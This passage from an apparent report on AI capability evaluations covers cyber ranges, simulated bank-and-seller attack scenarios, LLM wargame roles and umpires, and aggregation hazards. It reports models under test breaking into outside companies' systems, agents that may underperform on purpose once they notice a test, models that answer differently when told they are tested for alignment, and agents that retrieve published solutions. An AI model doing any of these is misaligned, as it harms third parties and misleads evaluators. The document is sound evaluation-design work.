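The players have to stay ignorant of the other domains until they attempt their handoffs. The biologist should attempt hers before any group discussion or informal conversation with the fraud specialist. After the debriefing she is no longer a novice in finance, so the next exercise needs a new biologist. Each exercise also produces only two attempts per handoff, far fewer than a reliable comparison between groups requires.

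The more serious weakness is that a trained scientist differs from an ordinary novice, even in a field she has never studied. She knows how to search technical literature, test a claim and keep going after a failed attempt. The black cell's members also had no biology experience, but they wrote RAND's best plan because they read research papers well. General ability may also matter. In the laboratory trial's internet-only group, people with stronger non-verbal reasoning were more likely to succeed at cell culture. The estimate for people with access to the models was similar but less certain.

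A pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, came close to a specialist swap. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) reports that the researchers chose employees with no experience of laboratory biology and asked them to make bacteria produce a marker peptide. The employees had varied backgrounds, but people who work at a national laboratory may be more comfortable with technical instructions than most of the public.

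How well an expert can stand in depends on which attacker the organisers have in mind. Anthropic's safety policy, as Zhang quotes it, includes people with "basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree. A swapped scientist is a reasonable substitute for that attacker, though perhaps a little too capable, but a poor one for someone who has never read a technical manual.

Organisers can measure the gap by asking ordinary novices to attempt one of the same handoffs. The third is a good choice because it needs no laboratory or bank. If 60 per cent of the swapped specialists but only 20 per cent of the novices complete it with the model's help, organisers should report the specialists' results as evidence about educated attackers. They should not divide the specialists' other results by three to estimate how novices would do, because scientific training may help much more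 with ordering a controlled material than with timing a rumour.

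## Can an AI agent be tested on a whole scenario inside a simulated environment?

A biologist can attempt the first handoff in the supplier story only once, because after that they know too much to repeat it. An AI agent can start afresh hundreds of times if someone builds an environment and resets it after each run. Computer security already has such environments, called cyber ranges, and some agents can now complete a difficult one from beginning to end. These ranges cover only one domain, so organisers would also need a simulated bank, seller and public to run the whole supplier story.

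### Thirty-two steps through a company network

A cyber range usually consists of virtual machines, which are computers that exist only as software. Builders connect them into a network and fill them with accounts, files and security settings like those of a real company. They give the agent a starting point, hacking tools, a goal and a limit on time or computation.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built a cyber range called The Last Ones, which simulates an attack on a small, weakly defended company. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes the attack as 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete them. A second range, Cooling Tower, centres on the control systems of an industrial plant, but an agent also has to get through ordinary office IT systems.

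AISI records how many of the 32 steps an agent completes and whether it reaches the end. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) explains that during a run, the agent learns only whether it has finished. Confirming each step would give it a hint. In the supplier story, telling an agent that it had found the right account would complete much of the first handoff for it.

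Whether a run succeeds can depend on the computing budget. Models read and write text in small chunks called tokens. AISI let its strongest models use up to 100 million tokens per run, and they were still making progress when they reached the limit. McFadyen and colleagues also tested models on software, mathematics and medicine, and found that newer models usually pulled ahead of older ones at large budgets, where they solved harder tasks. A test with a small fixed budget can therefore hide progress from one generation of models to the next.

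This is a particular danger for a long plan. An agent in the supplier story might spend its whole budget on the intrusion. If evaluators then recorded a failure at the first handoff, they would mistake a shortage of tokens for ignorance of banking. They should record how much budget remained at each handoff and repeat any run that ran out of tokens with a larger budget.

| Range | Model | Runs completed in full |
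|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Ten runs give only a rough estimate of a model's success rate. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate of about 7 to 65 per cent, so chance could explain the newer Mythos version's improvement on The Last Ones. Its success on Cooling Tower is better evidence of progress, because no model had completed that range before and the earlier version had got stuck in the office sections. On Zero Energy, 12 successes in 12 runs suggest a true rate of at least 74 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

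The first two ranges are easier to attack than real networks often are. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the attacker starts each run with access to the network, and nobody defends it. An agent also is not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm.

### Zero Energy

AISI's next range was harder, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in, according to *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 1 December 2026). The range simulates a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research, and the agent has to take control of the research section. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that AISI gave the agents only this objective. The agents achieved it by testing hypotheses, combining what they had learned from different systems and building their own tools.

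AISI spent five months building the range, and two models solved it the first time AISI used it. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median solution took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The five-hour figure in the title is for GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which cost about $50.

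A range without a planted route is more realistic, but a model's failure on it is harder to interpret. The builders of The Last Ones know that it has a solution, whereas AISI could not be sure that Zero Energy had one until a model found it. If every model had failed, nobody could have told whether the network was secure or the models were weak. Two other models succeeded, so GPT-5.6 Sol's failure is informative.

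AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) notes that the results do not reflect public use because AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test. The test network's machines had automatic protection, but no human or AI responded to intrusions. The network was also small, with no cloud services or real users, and its security updates dated from before September 2026.

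A configuration mistake also let the agents reach internal systems from the start. They had no login details, but they were in roughly the position of an attacker with an existing foothold, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The runs were not quite end-to-end, because AISI had accidentally given the agents something like the leg-up that a stuck red team can get under TIBER-EU. The next version of the range will test attacks from outside and inside separately, which should show how much a foothold helps.

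Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reaches a more cautious conclusion. The company found that the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws but did not successfully attack fully hardened targets. The two evaluators' findings could both be right, since they may mean different things by "hardened" and the unintended access may have mattered a good deal.

### The wiki that the agents did not search

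*AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) released a set of ranges that other researchers can run. The set has eight simulated company networks with 156 machines in total, of which 43 are on a route through the network and the other 113 are decoys. In some of the networks, a simulated defender reacts to suspicious activity such as repeated failed logins.

An agent gets credit for taking over a machine only if it leaves a marker file there. Separate software checks for the file, so an agent can't get credit by wrongly reporting success. The software also restores the network between runs.

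GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's Codex software, did best, completing 32 per cent of the tasks inside these networks and 46 per cent with detailed hints. These results date from June 2026, and each run was limited to two hours. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest solution of Zero Energy took more than five hours, so all 12 of its successful runs would have failed under a two-hour limit.

One failure in these tests closely resembles a missed handoff. To get through one network, agents needed passwords for the next system, which were stored in the company's internal wiki. Agents broke into the wiki but never found the passwords because they did not search it systematically. They had completed one step without recognising how it could help with the next. A similar failure in the supplier story would be an intruder taking over an employee's account but never checking whether she approves payments.

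The agents that solved Zero Energy may be better at this, since they combined findings from different systems. But in all these ranges, the handoffs connect one part of a network to another, or office computers to industrial ones. Each handoff usually transfers a password or control of a machine, and a hacker understands its value on both sides.

An agent that controls the supplier's network still has to find out what the bank will question and which seller will accept the money. It also has to realise that it needs money, whereas AISI told its agents exactly what to aim for. Cooling Tower comes closest to crossing domains, because industrial equipment follows physical rules that a hacker may not know. But its target is a machine that obeys commands, while a bank's fraud desk can phone the customer.

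Liu and colleagues left out phishing, other ways of deceiving people, and attacks through suppliers. Evaluators could calculate a handoff ratio within any of these ranges, but it would not predict the ratio for a plan that runs through a bank, a seller and a health department. Zorz notes that AISI also did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. Its results are therefore not evidence of bridging either.

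### Adding a bank, a seller and a newspaper

A joined environment would connect a cyber range to simulations of everything else in the story.

| Part | What it contains | How it behaves |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | An office network with staff accounts and invoices | Each account opens only the files its owner could see |
| Payment ledger | Balances, payees, limits and a fraud desk | Payments can go through, wait for a check or bounce |
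| Seller | A catalogue and rules for new customers | Orders can succeed or fail, and goods ship after a delay |
| Laboratory stand-in | An invented product with invented technical documents | Only one version suits the fictional purpose |
| Media feed | Local news, public posts and official statements | New posts can prompt questions and denials |
| Investigators | A duty desk with a queue of reports | Each report takes up staff time |

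These parts have to share one record of events. If the bank freezes the stolen money at 2:00, a payment to the seller at 2:05 must fail. The reference number planted in the supplier's account should also appear in the ledger and on the order.

The parts also need a common clock. Agents work much faster than banks, so evaluators may want to skip the two days a transfer takes. If they do, the fraud desk must still get its two days of checking, or the skip will help the attacker. Stopping the clock while the agent works would also help the attacker, because a slow agent could prepare every move without giving the bank time to react.

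Organisers would not have to write all of this software themselves. AgentCyberRange includes real applications such as PrestaShop, which runs online shops, and Apache OFBiz, which manages a company's orders and accounts. It also includes the publishing system WordPress and the forum software phpBB, which could carry the news and the rumours. Liu and colleagues chose these programs as targets for break-ins, so their copies contain security flaws. Organisers should install repaired copies, because an agent might otherwise hack the shop and mark its own order as paid, avoiding the second handoff.

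Software can also help assemble the test environment. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes ARCeR, which builds a cyber range from a plain-language description. AI agents look up documentation, write the settings and check that the parts are compatible, but experts still have to design the scenario. The survey also covers environments in which a quick, simplified simulation and a full virtual network share the same settings. There, organisers could find most of the broken rules in the simplified version before starting full runs.

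An invented product is a safe laboratory stand-in because nothing an agent learns about it applies to a dangerous material. But the agent also cannot use its knowledge of real biology, so the order stage mainly tests purchasing and careful reading. Biologists could make the invented documents about as hard to interpret as real ones, but measuring what the model knows about biology would still require a separate test.

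In July 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that models under test had broken into other companies' systems (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). Isolation is therefore now a design requirement. AISI kept internet access off throughout the Zero Energy runs, according to Thesis9. A joined environment needs the same separation in every part. The ledger must not connect to a real payment system, and posts in the media feed must not leave the environment.

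Isolation makes the test less realistic, since a real attacker could look up how payment limits work. Organisers can partly make up for this by giving the agent a stored collection of web pages to search. The collection should include many pages about unrelated companies, products and rules, because having only pages relevant to the plan would reveal the handoffs.

### Running the same day twice

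In a fully repeatable environment, everything that happens follows from three things:

next state = f(current state, agent's action, chance)

The state includes every balance, message and order, and f stands for the rules. Chance determines details such as when a clerk looks at the queue. If evaluators save the starting state and the random numbers, they can test two models on the same simulated day at the bank.

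Testing two models under the same conditions can greatly reduce the number of runs needed. Suppose each model completes the scenario half the time. The result of a single run has a variance (a measure of how much results scatter) of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If the models face unrelated conditions, the variance of the difference between their results is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. If they face the same conditions and their results have a correlation of 0.6, the variance of the difference falls to 0.5 − 2 × 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.2. Evaluators could then reach the same precision with 40 per cent as many runs.

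The correlation of 0.6 is invented and may be too high. Liu and colleagues saw the same agent make very different progress in repeated runs under the same settings. If most of the variation comes from the agents, giving them identical conditions will not help much.

Defenders that can reason make a simulated environment more realistic but less repeatable. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) compared AI attackers on networks with and without an AI defender. In a military intelligence scenario, the attacker took over all 16 machines without the defender and none with it. Across the scenarios, defenders cut the attackers' success to between 0 and 55 per cent. Most of the researchers work for companies that sell cyber ranges or AI security models, so they have some interest in the conclusion.

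An attacker's result depends heavily on the quality of the defender. In a business scenario, a smaller AI model acting as defender spotted the attacker quickly but failed to change stolen passwords and locked itself out. The attacker took 11 of 13 machines, as many as with no defender. A high score against an AI fraud desk could likewise mean that the attacker was good or the fraud desk was bad. The interaction also differs in each run, even when both sides use the same models.

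Evaluators could therefore use two versions of the bank. The first would follow fixed rules written by a fraud investigator, and evaluators would use it to compare models. The second would have people or AI models on the fraud desk. It would run less often, to check whether plans that beat the fixed rules also get past someone who asks questions. If most of those plans fail, the organisers should rewrite the rules before trusting the comparisons.

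Repeating an unchanged scenario for years also creates a risk that the answers may leak. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues saw agents retrieve published solutions to the exercises they were attempting. Open ranges such as AgentCyberRange are easier for other researchers to check, but their answers are also more likely to leak. Organisers could publish the software and keep the scenarios private, changing the names, accounts and dates for each round of tests. They also need some scenarios with different handoffs, because renaming the supplier will not help if the agent already knows that the plan goes through a bank.

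### When the agent notices the test

An agent may work out that its surroundings are artificial if, for example, nobody at a company sends email or a bank has only three customers. The agent might then hold back, which would make it look less capable than it is. Or it might take conspicuous risks that it would avoid on a real network, and on an undefended range nobody would respond to them.

Organisers can make the environment less obviously artificial by filling it with ordinary activity, such as invoices, complaints about the printer and payments unrelated to the plan. This also makes the handoffs more realistic. For example, finding the employee who approves payments is a better test if 40 other people work there and most of their messages are irrelevant.

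To check whether recognizing the simulation affects the results, evaluators could tell the agent in half of the runs that everything is simulated. If it completes 12 of 40 runs when told and 26 of 40 when not told, knowing about the simulation would appear to reduce its performance. Evaluators should then suspect that some of the failures in the runs where it wasn't told happened because it guessed. Similar results in the two groups would be only mildly reassuring, because the agent might have guessed without being told. Evaluators could then vary the clues by running the scenario with and without the background activity.

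Evaluators can also look for failures that make little sense. Suppose an agent always completes the fraud stage when that stage is tested alone but regularly fails it in the full scenario. If the agent wrote down the account's payment limit correctly and then exceeded it in run after run, evaluators should consider whether it was failing on purpose.

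## Can language models play the attacker and the responders?

The supplier story has many roles, and few organisers can keep a banker, a press officer and a duty epidemiologist available for dozens of runs. Organisers may therefore want language models to play some of these roles.

Organisers give a model instructions that specify whom it plays, what that person wants and which moves it may make. They also give it documents containing what the person would know. On each turn, software has to show the model a record of earlier turns, which serves as its memory, because the model doesn't otherwise retain them.

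| Part | Instructions | Documents | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary (the thief) | Get the stand-in without being caught | What the attacker's profile allows | Its own moves and their visible results |
| Agency (the fraud desk) | Stop theft without blocking ordinary payments | The bank's written checks | Cases the desk has handled |
| Public (a parent near the school) | React as this person would | Age, job, news habits | Posts this person has seen |
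| Umpire | Decide what each move achieves | The rules and all the moves | Every earlier ruling |
| Judge | Score the finished run | A scoring guide | Nothing from other runs |

Each role's memory is easy to get wrong. If the software shows the model playing the fraud desk everything that has happened so far, the model will detect the theft by reading the thief's moves.

In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), models played the leaders of two nuclear powers in a crisis. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Older events faded from its memory, except those in which the opponent had gone far beyond its announced intentions.

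Models can also help with an exercise without playing a participant. *Rethinking Wargame Design and Analysis in the Modern Age*, by Compton, Sampson and Mroszczyk, reports that more than 700 people took part in the US Naval War College's Global 21 wargame, where the organisers tried AI tools for analysing events during play.

### Red Kraken

On 21 July 2026, members of two committees of the US House of Representatives played the US side against Red Kraken, an AI agent that played the Chinese side. CSIS built the agent and trained it on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *House Homeland, China Select Members Participate in War Game Exercise* (2026) describes the training material as academic research and public information on both countries' cyber strategies.

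The scenario was a crisis over Taiwan in summer 2027, in which China wanted to slow the movement of American forces. Each side divided a limited supply of counters among ten targets. Five were traditional, such as ports and railways, and five involved newer weaknesses, such as logistics software and misinformation. A side won a target by having three more counters there than its opponent.

In the first move, the Americans spread out their defences and Red Kraken concentrated on West Coast ports, disrupting them for three to five days. In the second, the Americans protected the main transport hubs, so the agent added attacks on logistics software and on the IT companies that connect shippers with the government. In the third, it targeted the data that planners use to forecast demand and schedule cargo.

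In CSIS's exercise, the politicians faced an opponent that changed its plan in response to theirs, which the scripted crises in RAND's exercises could not do. They also saw the gaps left by spreading a defence thinly across everything. The evidence does not support CSIS's stronger conclusion that the exercise demonstrated how effectively a trained agent can mimic Beijing. CSIS also wants Congress to test draft laws against such agents.

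Nobody seems to have checked whether Beijing would have made the same choices. CSIS does not name the underlying model, and it reports no repeat runs or comparison with China specialists. Outsiders could not judge the play either, because reporters had to leave the room before it began, according to Defense One's *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game*.

Under these rules, any sensible opponent would also attack weakly defended targets. Suppose, for illustration, that each side has 30 counters and Washington puts three on every target. An attacker who can see this puts six on each of five targets and wins all five. A one-line program could choose this allocation without knowing anything about China.

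CSIS could test the agent by having it, a China specialist and the one-line program each attack the same defences. The training on Chinese doctrine is useful only if the agent's choices are closer than the program's to the specialist's. Even the specialist would be an imperfect standard. The National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024) noted that in an earlier Taiwan simulation, Americans had played China and might have projected their own thinking onto it.

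The game covered several domains, but as CSIS describes the rules, each side won or lost each target separately, so stealing passwords did not make the ports easier to attack. Red Kraken could therefore do well without handing off anything from one attack to the next.

### Do models act like people?

Research on this began with models that are now obsolete. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues had five models run eight imaginary countries from three starting points: a neutral one, an invasion and a cyberattack. According to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), all five were prone to sudden escalation, even to nuclear weapons. Also in 2024, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with human national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne's summary of the study, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts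 and were easily swayed by how the scenario was framed.

In Payne's tournament, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games with 329 turns in total. Both sides made nuclear threats in 95 per cent of the games. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. The models could also choose from eight kinds of concession, ranging from a minimal one to complete surrender, but no model picked any of them in roughly 650 choices.

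GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne cautions that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so something else in those scenarios may have contributed to the difference.

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, saw much calmer play. Their models got through a border crisis between two nuclear powers without a war, even in a second version that gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons. The models launched nuclear attacks only in a third version, which instructed that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. But League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and their models wrote their own moves while Payne's chose from a list, so it isn't clear why the two studies differ.

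These results suggest that a model playing a thief with orders to obtain the stand-in may keep going when a person would take the money and disappear. Organisers should tell the model what the thief stands to lose, and check in trial runs whether it ever gives up.

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with groups of students in four crisis simulations. Models and students read the same briefings and chose from the same lists of actions. In the first round, the models made the same choice as the students 25 to 54 per cent of the time, depending on the model. In the second round, this fell to between 16 and 33 per cent. Each list had three to six options, so picking at random would have matched the students 17 to 33 per cent of the time, about as often as the models did in the second round.

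Two groups of students might not have agreed with each other either, so this result may be less bad than it sounds. Each role seems to have had only one group, so we can't tell. The models came closest to the students in a simulated wildfire, where the roles included an emergency agency and a power company. In all four simulations, the models' explanations focused on cooperation and stability, with little adversarial reasoning. This is weak evidence, but it suggests that models may be more convincing as responders than as attackers.

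A single sentence in the instructions can change how a model plays. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The study collected 12,800 answers, using 32 versions of the situation, two sets of instructions and ten repetitions. Adding the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" lowered the average rating from 20.7 to 7.3, and all 20 models became less willing.

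The extra sentence also changed which factor influenced the answers most. This was the chance of success for 17 of the 20 models without the sentence, but civilian deaths for 12 of them with it. An organiser who tells a model playing a thief that it is taking part in a safety test may therefore make it more timid and change its priorities.

### A hundred copies of one clerk

Organisers can have a language model play the fraud desk in hundreds of runs, acting suspicious in one and overworked in the next, much as they can with the software personas that play novices. A model can also stand in for a missing participant. If no health official is free, a model working from the department's procedures is probably better than a hacker guessing what a health official would do.

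But 100 runs with the same model are not like 100 different clerks. If its decisions resemble each other, the number of independent clerks they are worth is

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of runs and r is the correlation between the decisions in any two of them. With 100 runs and an invented correlation of 0.2, the result is 100 ÷ 20.8, or about five clerks. The organisers would learn more about this model from extra runs, but hardly anything more about banks.

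Using several model families helps. Twenty runs from each of five developers' models would be equivalent to about 21 clerks if the families were independent, but they probably are not, because they learn from much of the same text. In the study by Solopova and colleagues, agreement was slightly higher among the models alone than among the models and students together.

Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, doubts that even a model that mirrored human decision-making would capture how weird people are. This may matter little when a model plays a fraud desk that follows written rules, but it matters more when the model plays the thief, because a real thief might panic, boast to a friend or order from the wrong company.

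Models may also follow their role descriptions too closely. Gemini repeatedly described its unpredictability as a strategic tool, which Payne treats as a sign of the model's character. Some of that behaviour may have come from his instructions, which described one of the two leaders as unpredictable. Similarly, if organisers tell a model to play a careless fraud officer and it misses the theft, they learn little about how real fraud officers would act.

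Models may also refuse to play their roles. In *Biorisk-gym*, Dalal, Kasarla and Laino (2026) built a prototype at a weekend hackathon in which one model plays an attacker seeking biological help, a second is the model under test, and a third scores its answers. Several models they tried as attacker or judge refused so often that they had to settle for others. Refusals can also distort results. If a model playing a thief declines to place an order, a careless evaluator might record that the seller stopped it. A more compliant model solves that problem but may be less capable.

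### A simulated town

The supplier story needs residents to react to the false news. Organisers could write profiles of 400 residents with different jobs, ages and news habits, and have a model answer for each one. Each resident would see the rumour and the health department's denial, then decide whether to ignore them, share them or call the department. The organisers would have results within minutes, so they could test ten versions of the denial in an afternoon.

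Solopova and colleagues cite research in which characters driven by language models kept stable identities and behaved believably in a virtual community. They also cite evidence that models have limits as stand-ins for survey respondents.

Organisers would therefore have to check the simulated town against panels of real readers, for example by showing both the same 12 old rumours. If the town always predicts double the real number of calls but ranks the rumours in the right order, organisers can use it to choose between two denials, but not to forecast the queue at the duty desk. If it ranks them wrongly, they can't use it for either. The simulated residents may also be especially receptive to posts by the model that plays them, so a different model should write the rumour.

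### When the umpire rules twice

Matlin (2026), in *Position*, points out that when a language model both plays and adjudicates, its words determine what an actor attempts and what then happens in the game. He argues that no such wargame should inform policy or crisis response without a safety case that others can audit.

*Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) measured how stable a model's rulings are by having models rule again on 378 player actions from nine games about the Hugging Face break-in, using the same dice rolls. In one example, a player claimed a 60 per cent chance of success and rolled a 10 on a 20-sided die. The action succeeded under the rulebook but failed when Gemini 3.1 Pro set the target itself.

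The consistency of the outcomes depended most on how much freedom the umpire had. Rerunning the same model changed 3 to 6 per cent of the outcomes when Epstein let it adjust the rulebook's target, and 14 to 16 per cent when it set the target alone. Switching between models from Anthropic and Google added only about three percentage points to this, and nine games are too few to be sure of even that increase.

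In the supplier story, an umpire rules on three handoffs. If each ruling has a 15 per cent chance of changing on a second run, and the rulings are independent, at least one changes in about 39 per cent of reruns (1 − 0.85³). If the chance is 5 per cent, the figure falls to about 14 per cent. Organisers should therefore write rules for each handoff and let a model adjust them only within limits.

Success rates can hide this instability. When Epstein also tried a panel of four models from different developers, the panel changed 40 of the rulebook's outcomes, but successes rose only from 271 to 279 because the changes went in both directions. One of the exercise's published findings rested on 15 rulings and shifted every time a model ruled again. A finding about a single handoff could be just as unstable.

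The panel was also bad at showing which of its rulings might be wrong. Its members could answer "not sure" but never did in 1,511 rulings, and they disagreed about as much over stable outcomes as over ones that changed. Organisers who want people to check some of the rulings should therefore choose those rulings at random instead of relying on the models to flag the hard ones.

Epstein measured consistency, not accuracy, so a model that always made the same mistake would appear perfectly consistent. The exercise also came from his own project. He plans to have people rule blind on 40 of the actions, which would begin to show whether the models rule sensibly.

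### Judging a model from the same family

Dalal and colleagues tested three models on 12 scenarios, with six turns in each. The judge rated every answer for engagement, specificity and accuracy, and they combined the ratings into a score between 0 and 1.

| Model under test | Average highest score |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.716 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.458 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.047 |

Dalal and colleagues name Haiku as the attacker and judge, but also write that they ended up using Llama because other models refused. Either way, one of the models under test was helping to test itself. The scoring is also unclear, because their formula cannot produce a score below 0.0625, yet Sonnet's average is lower. The study used $15 of computing credit, and they present it only as a prototype.

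The circularity matters because models tend to favour their own writing. Panickssery and colleagues, cited by Epstein, found that this bias is stronger in models that are better at recognising their own text. Evaluators can estimate the effect by having judges from two model families score attackers from both. The example below uses invented scores.

| | Judge from family A | Judge from family B |
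|---|---|---|
| Attacker from family A | 70 | 62 |
| Attacker from family B | 60 | 68 |

Scores average 69 within a family and 61 across families, so the judges seem to score attackers from their own family about eight points higher. Averaged over both judges, the attackers score 66 and 64. Using only the judge from family A would have shown a ten-point lead instead of a two-point one.

Using models from different families cannot fix a mistake that all the models share. Suppose the models playing the thief, the fraud desk and the judge all work from the false premise that banks never question payments from established customers. The thief's plan relies on this, the fraud desk lets the payment through and the judge gives the plan a high score, though a real bank would have stopped the payment. Dalal and colleagues describe a similar problem in biology, where a weak judge may accept a plausible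 protocol that contains a subtle error. They suggest having experts score a sample independently and measuring how often the judge agrees with them.

Organisers can apply the same idea to every role through calibration games, in which people play some of the roles that models will later take over. For example, real fraud staff and a model could each review the same 50 payments, ten of them from the thief. Suppose the staff freeze six of the thief's payments and two of the 40 ordinary ones, while the model freezes nine of the thief's and 12 ordinary ones. The model catches more of the thief's payments, but it also freezes 30 per cent of the ordinary ones, which a bank would be unlikely to tolerate. The organisers could then rewrite the model's instructions and test them on 50 new payments, since the new instructions might work on the first 50 only by luck.

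Other fraud specialists should then compare the decisions without knowing which came from people. Because models have a recognisable style, the organisers should first reduce each decision to the same short record of what the desk did, when, and which check it relied on. If the model freezes far more payments than the staff do, the organisers should trust that count even if the specialists find the model's reasons plausible.

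## When does combining specialists' knowledge create a hazard of its own?

A bank knows how long it takes to check a suspicious payment, and a laboratory seller knows how soon it ships an order. Neither fact would help a criminal much alone, but someone who knows both can tell whether the goods leave before the bank finishes checking. This is an aggregation hazard, a danger created by combining pieces of information that are each harmless alone. A joint exercise gathers people who each know some of these facts and asks them to find the connections, so its organisers have to decide who may see the result.

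### The mosaic theory

American lawyers call this idea the mosaic theory. One of its main sources is *CIA v. Sims*, a 1985 case about MKULTRA, a Cold War CIA research programme on brainwashing and interrogation. People had used the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public access to government records, to request the names of the researchers and their institutions. The US Supreme Court ruled that the researchers were intelligence sources, so the CIA could keep their names secret. It also let the agency withhold the names of institutions, because someone who knew about the project could often work out from an institution's name who had done the research there.

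The court also gave a simpler example, in which a foreign government learns that the CIA subscribes to an obscure Eastern European technical journal. Anyone could read the journal, but the CIA's interest in it was worth keeping secret. The judges added that an agency might reveal something secret merely by explaining why it had to withhold information.

The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) contains a more precise rule. Under section 1.7(e), officials may classify a compilation of unclassified items if it reveals an additional association or relationship that the individual items do not. That relationship must also meet the usual standards for classification, which require an official to identify or describe the damage that disclosure could do. The order covers only information that the government owns, controls or produces, or that others produce for it, so an AI company's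 own exercise would normally fall outside it, but the exercise's organisers could use the same test. In the example of the bank and the seller, the additional relationship is that the goods leave first.

David Pozen, then a law student at Yale, examined the mosaic theory in a 2005 article. According to the abstract in FreeGovInfo's *New paper on "The Mosaic Theory"*, he accepted that the theory was "essentially valid" but argued that agencies applied it in ways nobody could disprove. He said in WNYC Studios' *Sum of Its Parts* that almost any fact could become more dangerous in some context, so officials could use the argument to withhold practically anything. His worst example was a case in which a court let the government close a whole category of deportation hearings without reviewing each one. Jaffer (2010), in *The Mosaic Theory*, also accepts the theory as a fact about the world but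 notes that people usually offer it as an argument.

Pozen knew of only one case under the Freedom of Information Act in which the government's mosaic argument failed. A reporter requested summary statistics on how often the FBI used search warrants without immediately telling the target. The government argued that adversaries could adapt if they knew the pattern, but the court ordered it to release the figures. A joint exercise produces similar statistics, such as the share of plans that survived the handoffs, and these seem much safer to publish than the plans themselves.

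### What a joint exercise leaves behind

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details. An attention hazard comes from pointing out an especially potent idea or fact, even if it is already public, because this saves an attacker from searching through countless possibilities.

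A biology test can create all of these within its own field, but a joint exercise also leaves behind some about the connections between fields.

| What the exercise creates | How an attacker could use it |
|---|---|
| A ranked list of workable routes | Skip the search for a plan |
| A record of which handoff failed and why | Learn which problem to solve or which specialist to recruit |
| Transcripts of the AI system's help across handoffs | Copy the questions that produced useful answers |
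| People who know the whole plan | Bribe, threaten or deceive one of them |

The ranked list matters because it reduces trial and error. Suppose there are five ways to carry out each of the four stages in the supplier story, which makes 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625 routes, and only three routes work. Someone trying them at random, without repeats, would need on average (625 + 1) ÷ (3 + 1) ≈ 157 attempts to find one that works. With the ranked list, they would find one on the first attempt.

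A report that contains only failed attempts can still help criminals. If it shows that three of the five ways of paying never work, 250 routes remain and the average falls to about 63. Real criminals would save less than this because they don't choose at random.

Specialists in a joint exercise will remember what they learned even if the organisers delete the transcript. That knowledge could make them targets, a risk Bostrom calls a "knowing-too-much hazard". They may not have faced this risk before, and the organisers should tell them about it before they agree to take part.

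The size of the aggregation hazard also depends on what the exercise finds. If the AI system is good at connecting facts across domains, an attacker who has it may be able to do this with published facts, without anyone's list. The list then adds less to the hazard, but publishing the pieces separately becomes less safe.

### Why not keep the parts separate?

The handoffs between stages are the most sensitive part of the exercise, and they are also what the organisers want to measure. If the organisers let each specialist see only one stage, nobody would attempt the handoffs, and the joint exercise would become four single-domain tests.

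Stand-ins reduce the hazard without removing any handoffs. The release policy of *BioDisclose* (2026), a test of whether AI models reveal dangerous biomedical information, similarly replaces restricted substances, operational figures and procedures with abstract placeholders in the public descriptions of its 24 scenarios. The structure and context remain, so other researchers can see how the test works.

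Substituting invented details works well when the details themselves are dangerous. In the supplier story, replacing the controlled material with an invented product protects the biology but leaves the sequence of theft, purchase and distraction intact. A joint exercise may need to hide much of the structure that makes *BioDisclose* checkable. Organisers could also invent the bank's rules, but the less those rules resemble a real bank's, the less the result reveals about real attacks.

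### One person who sees everything

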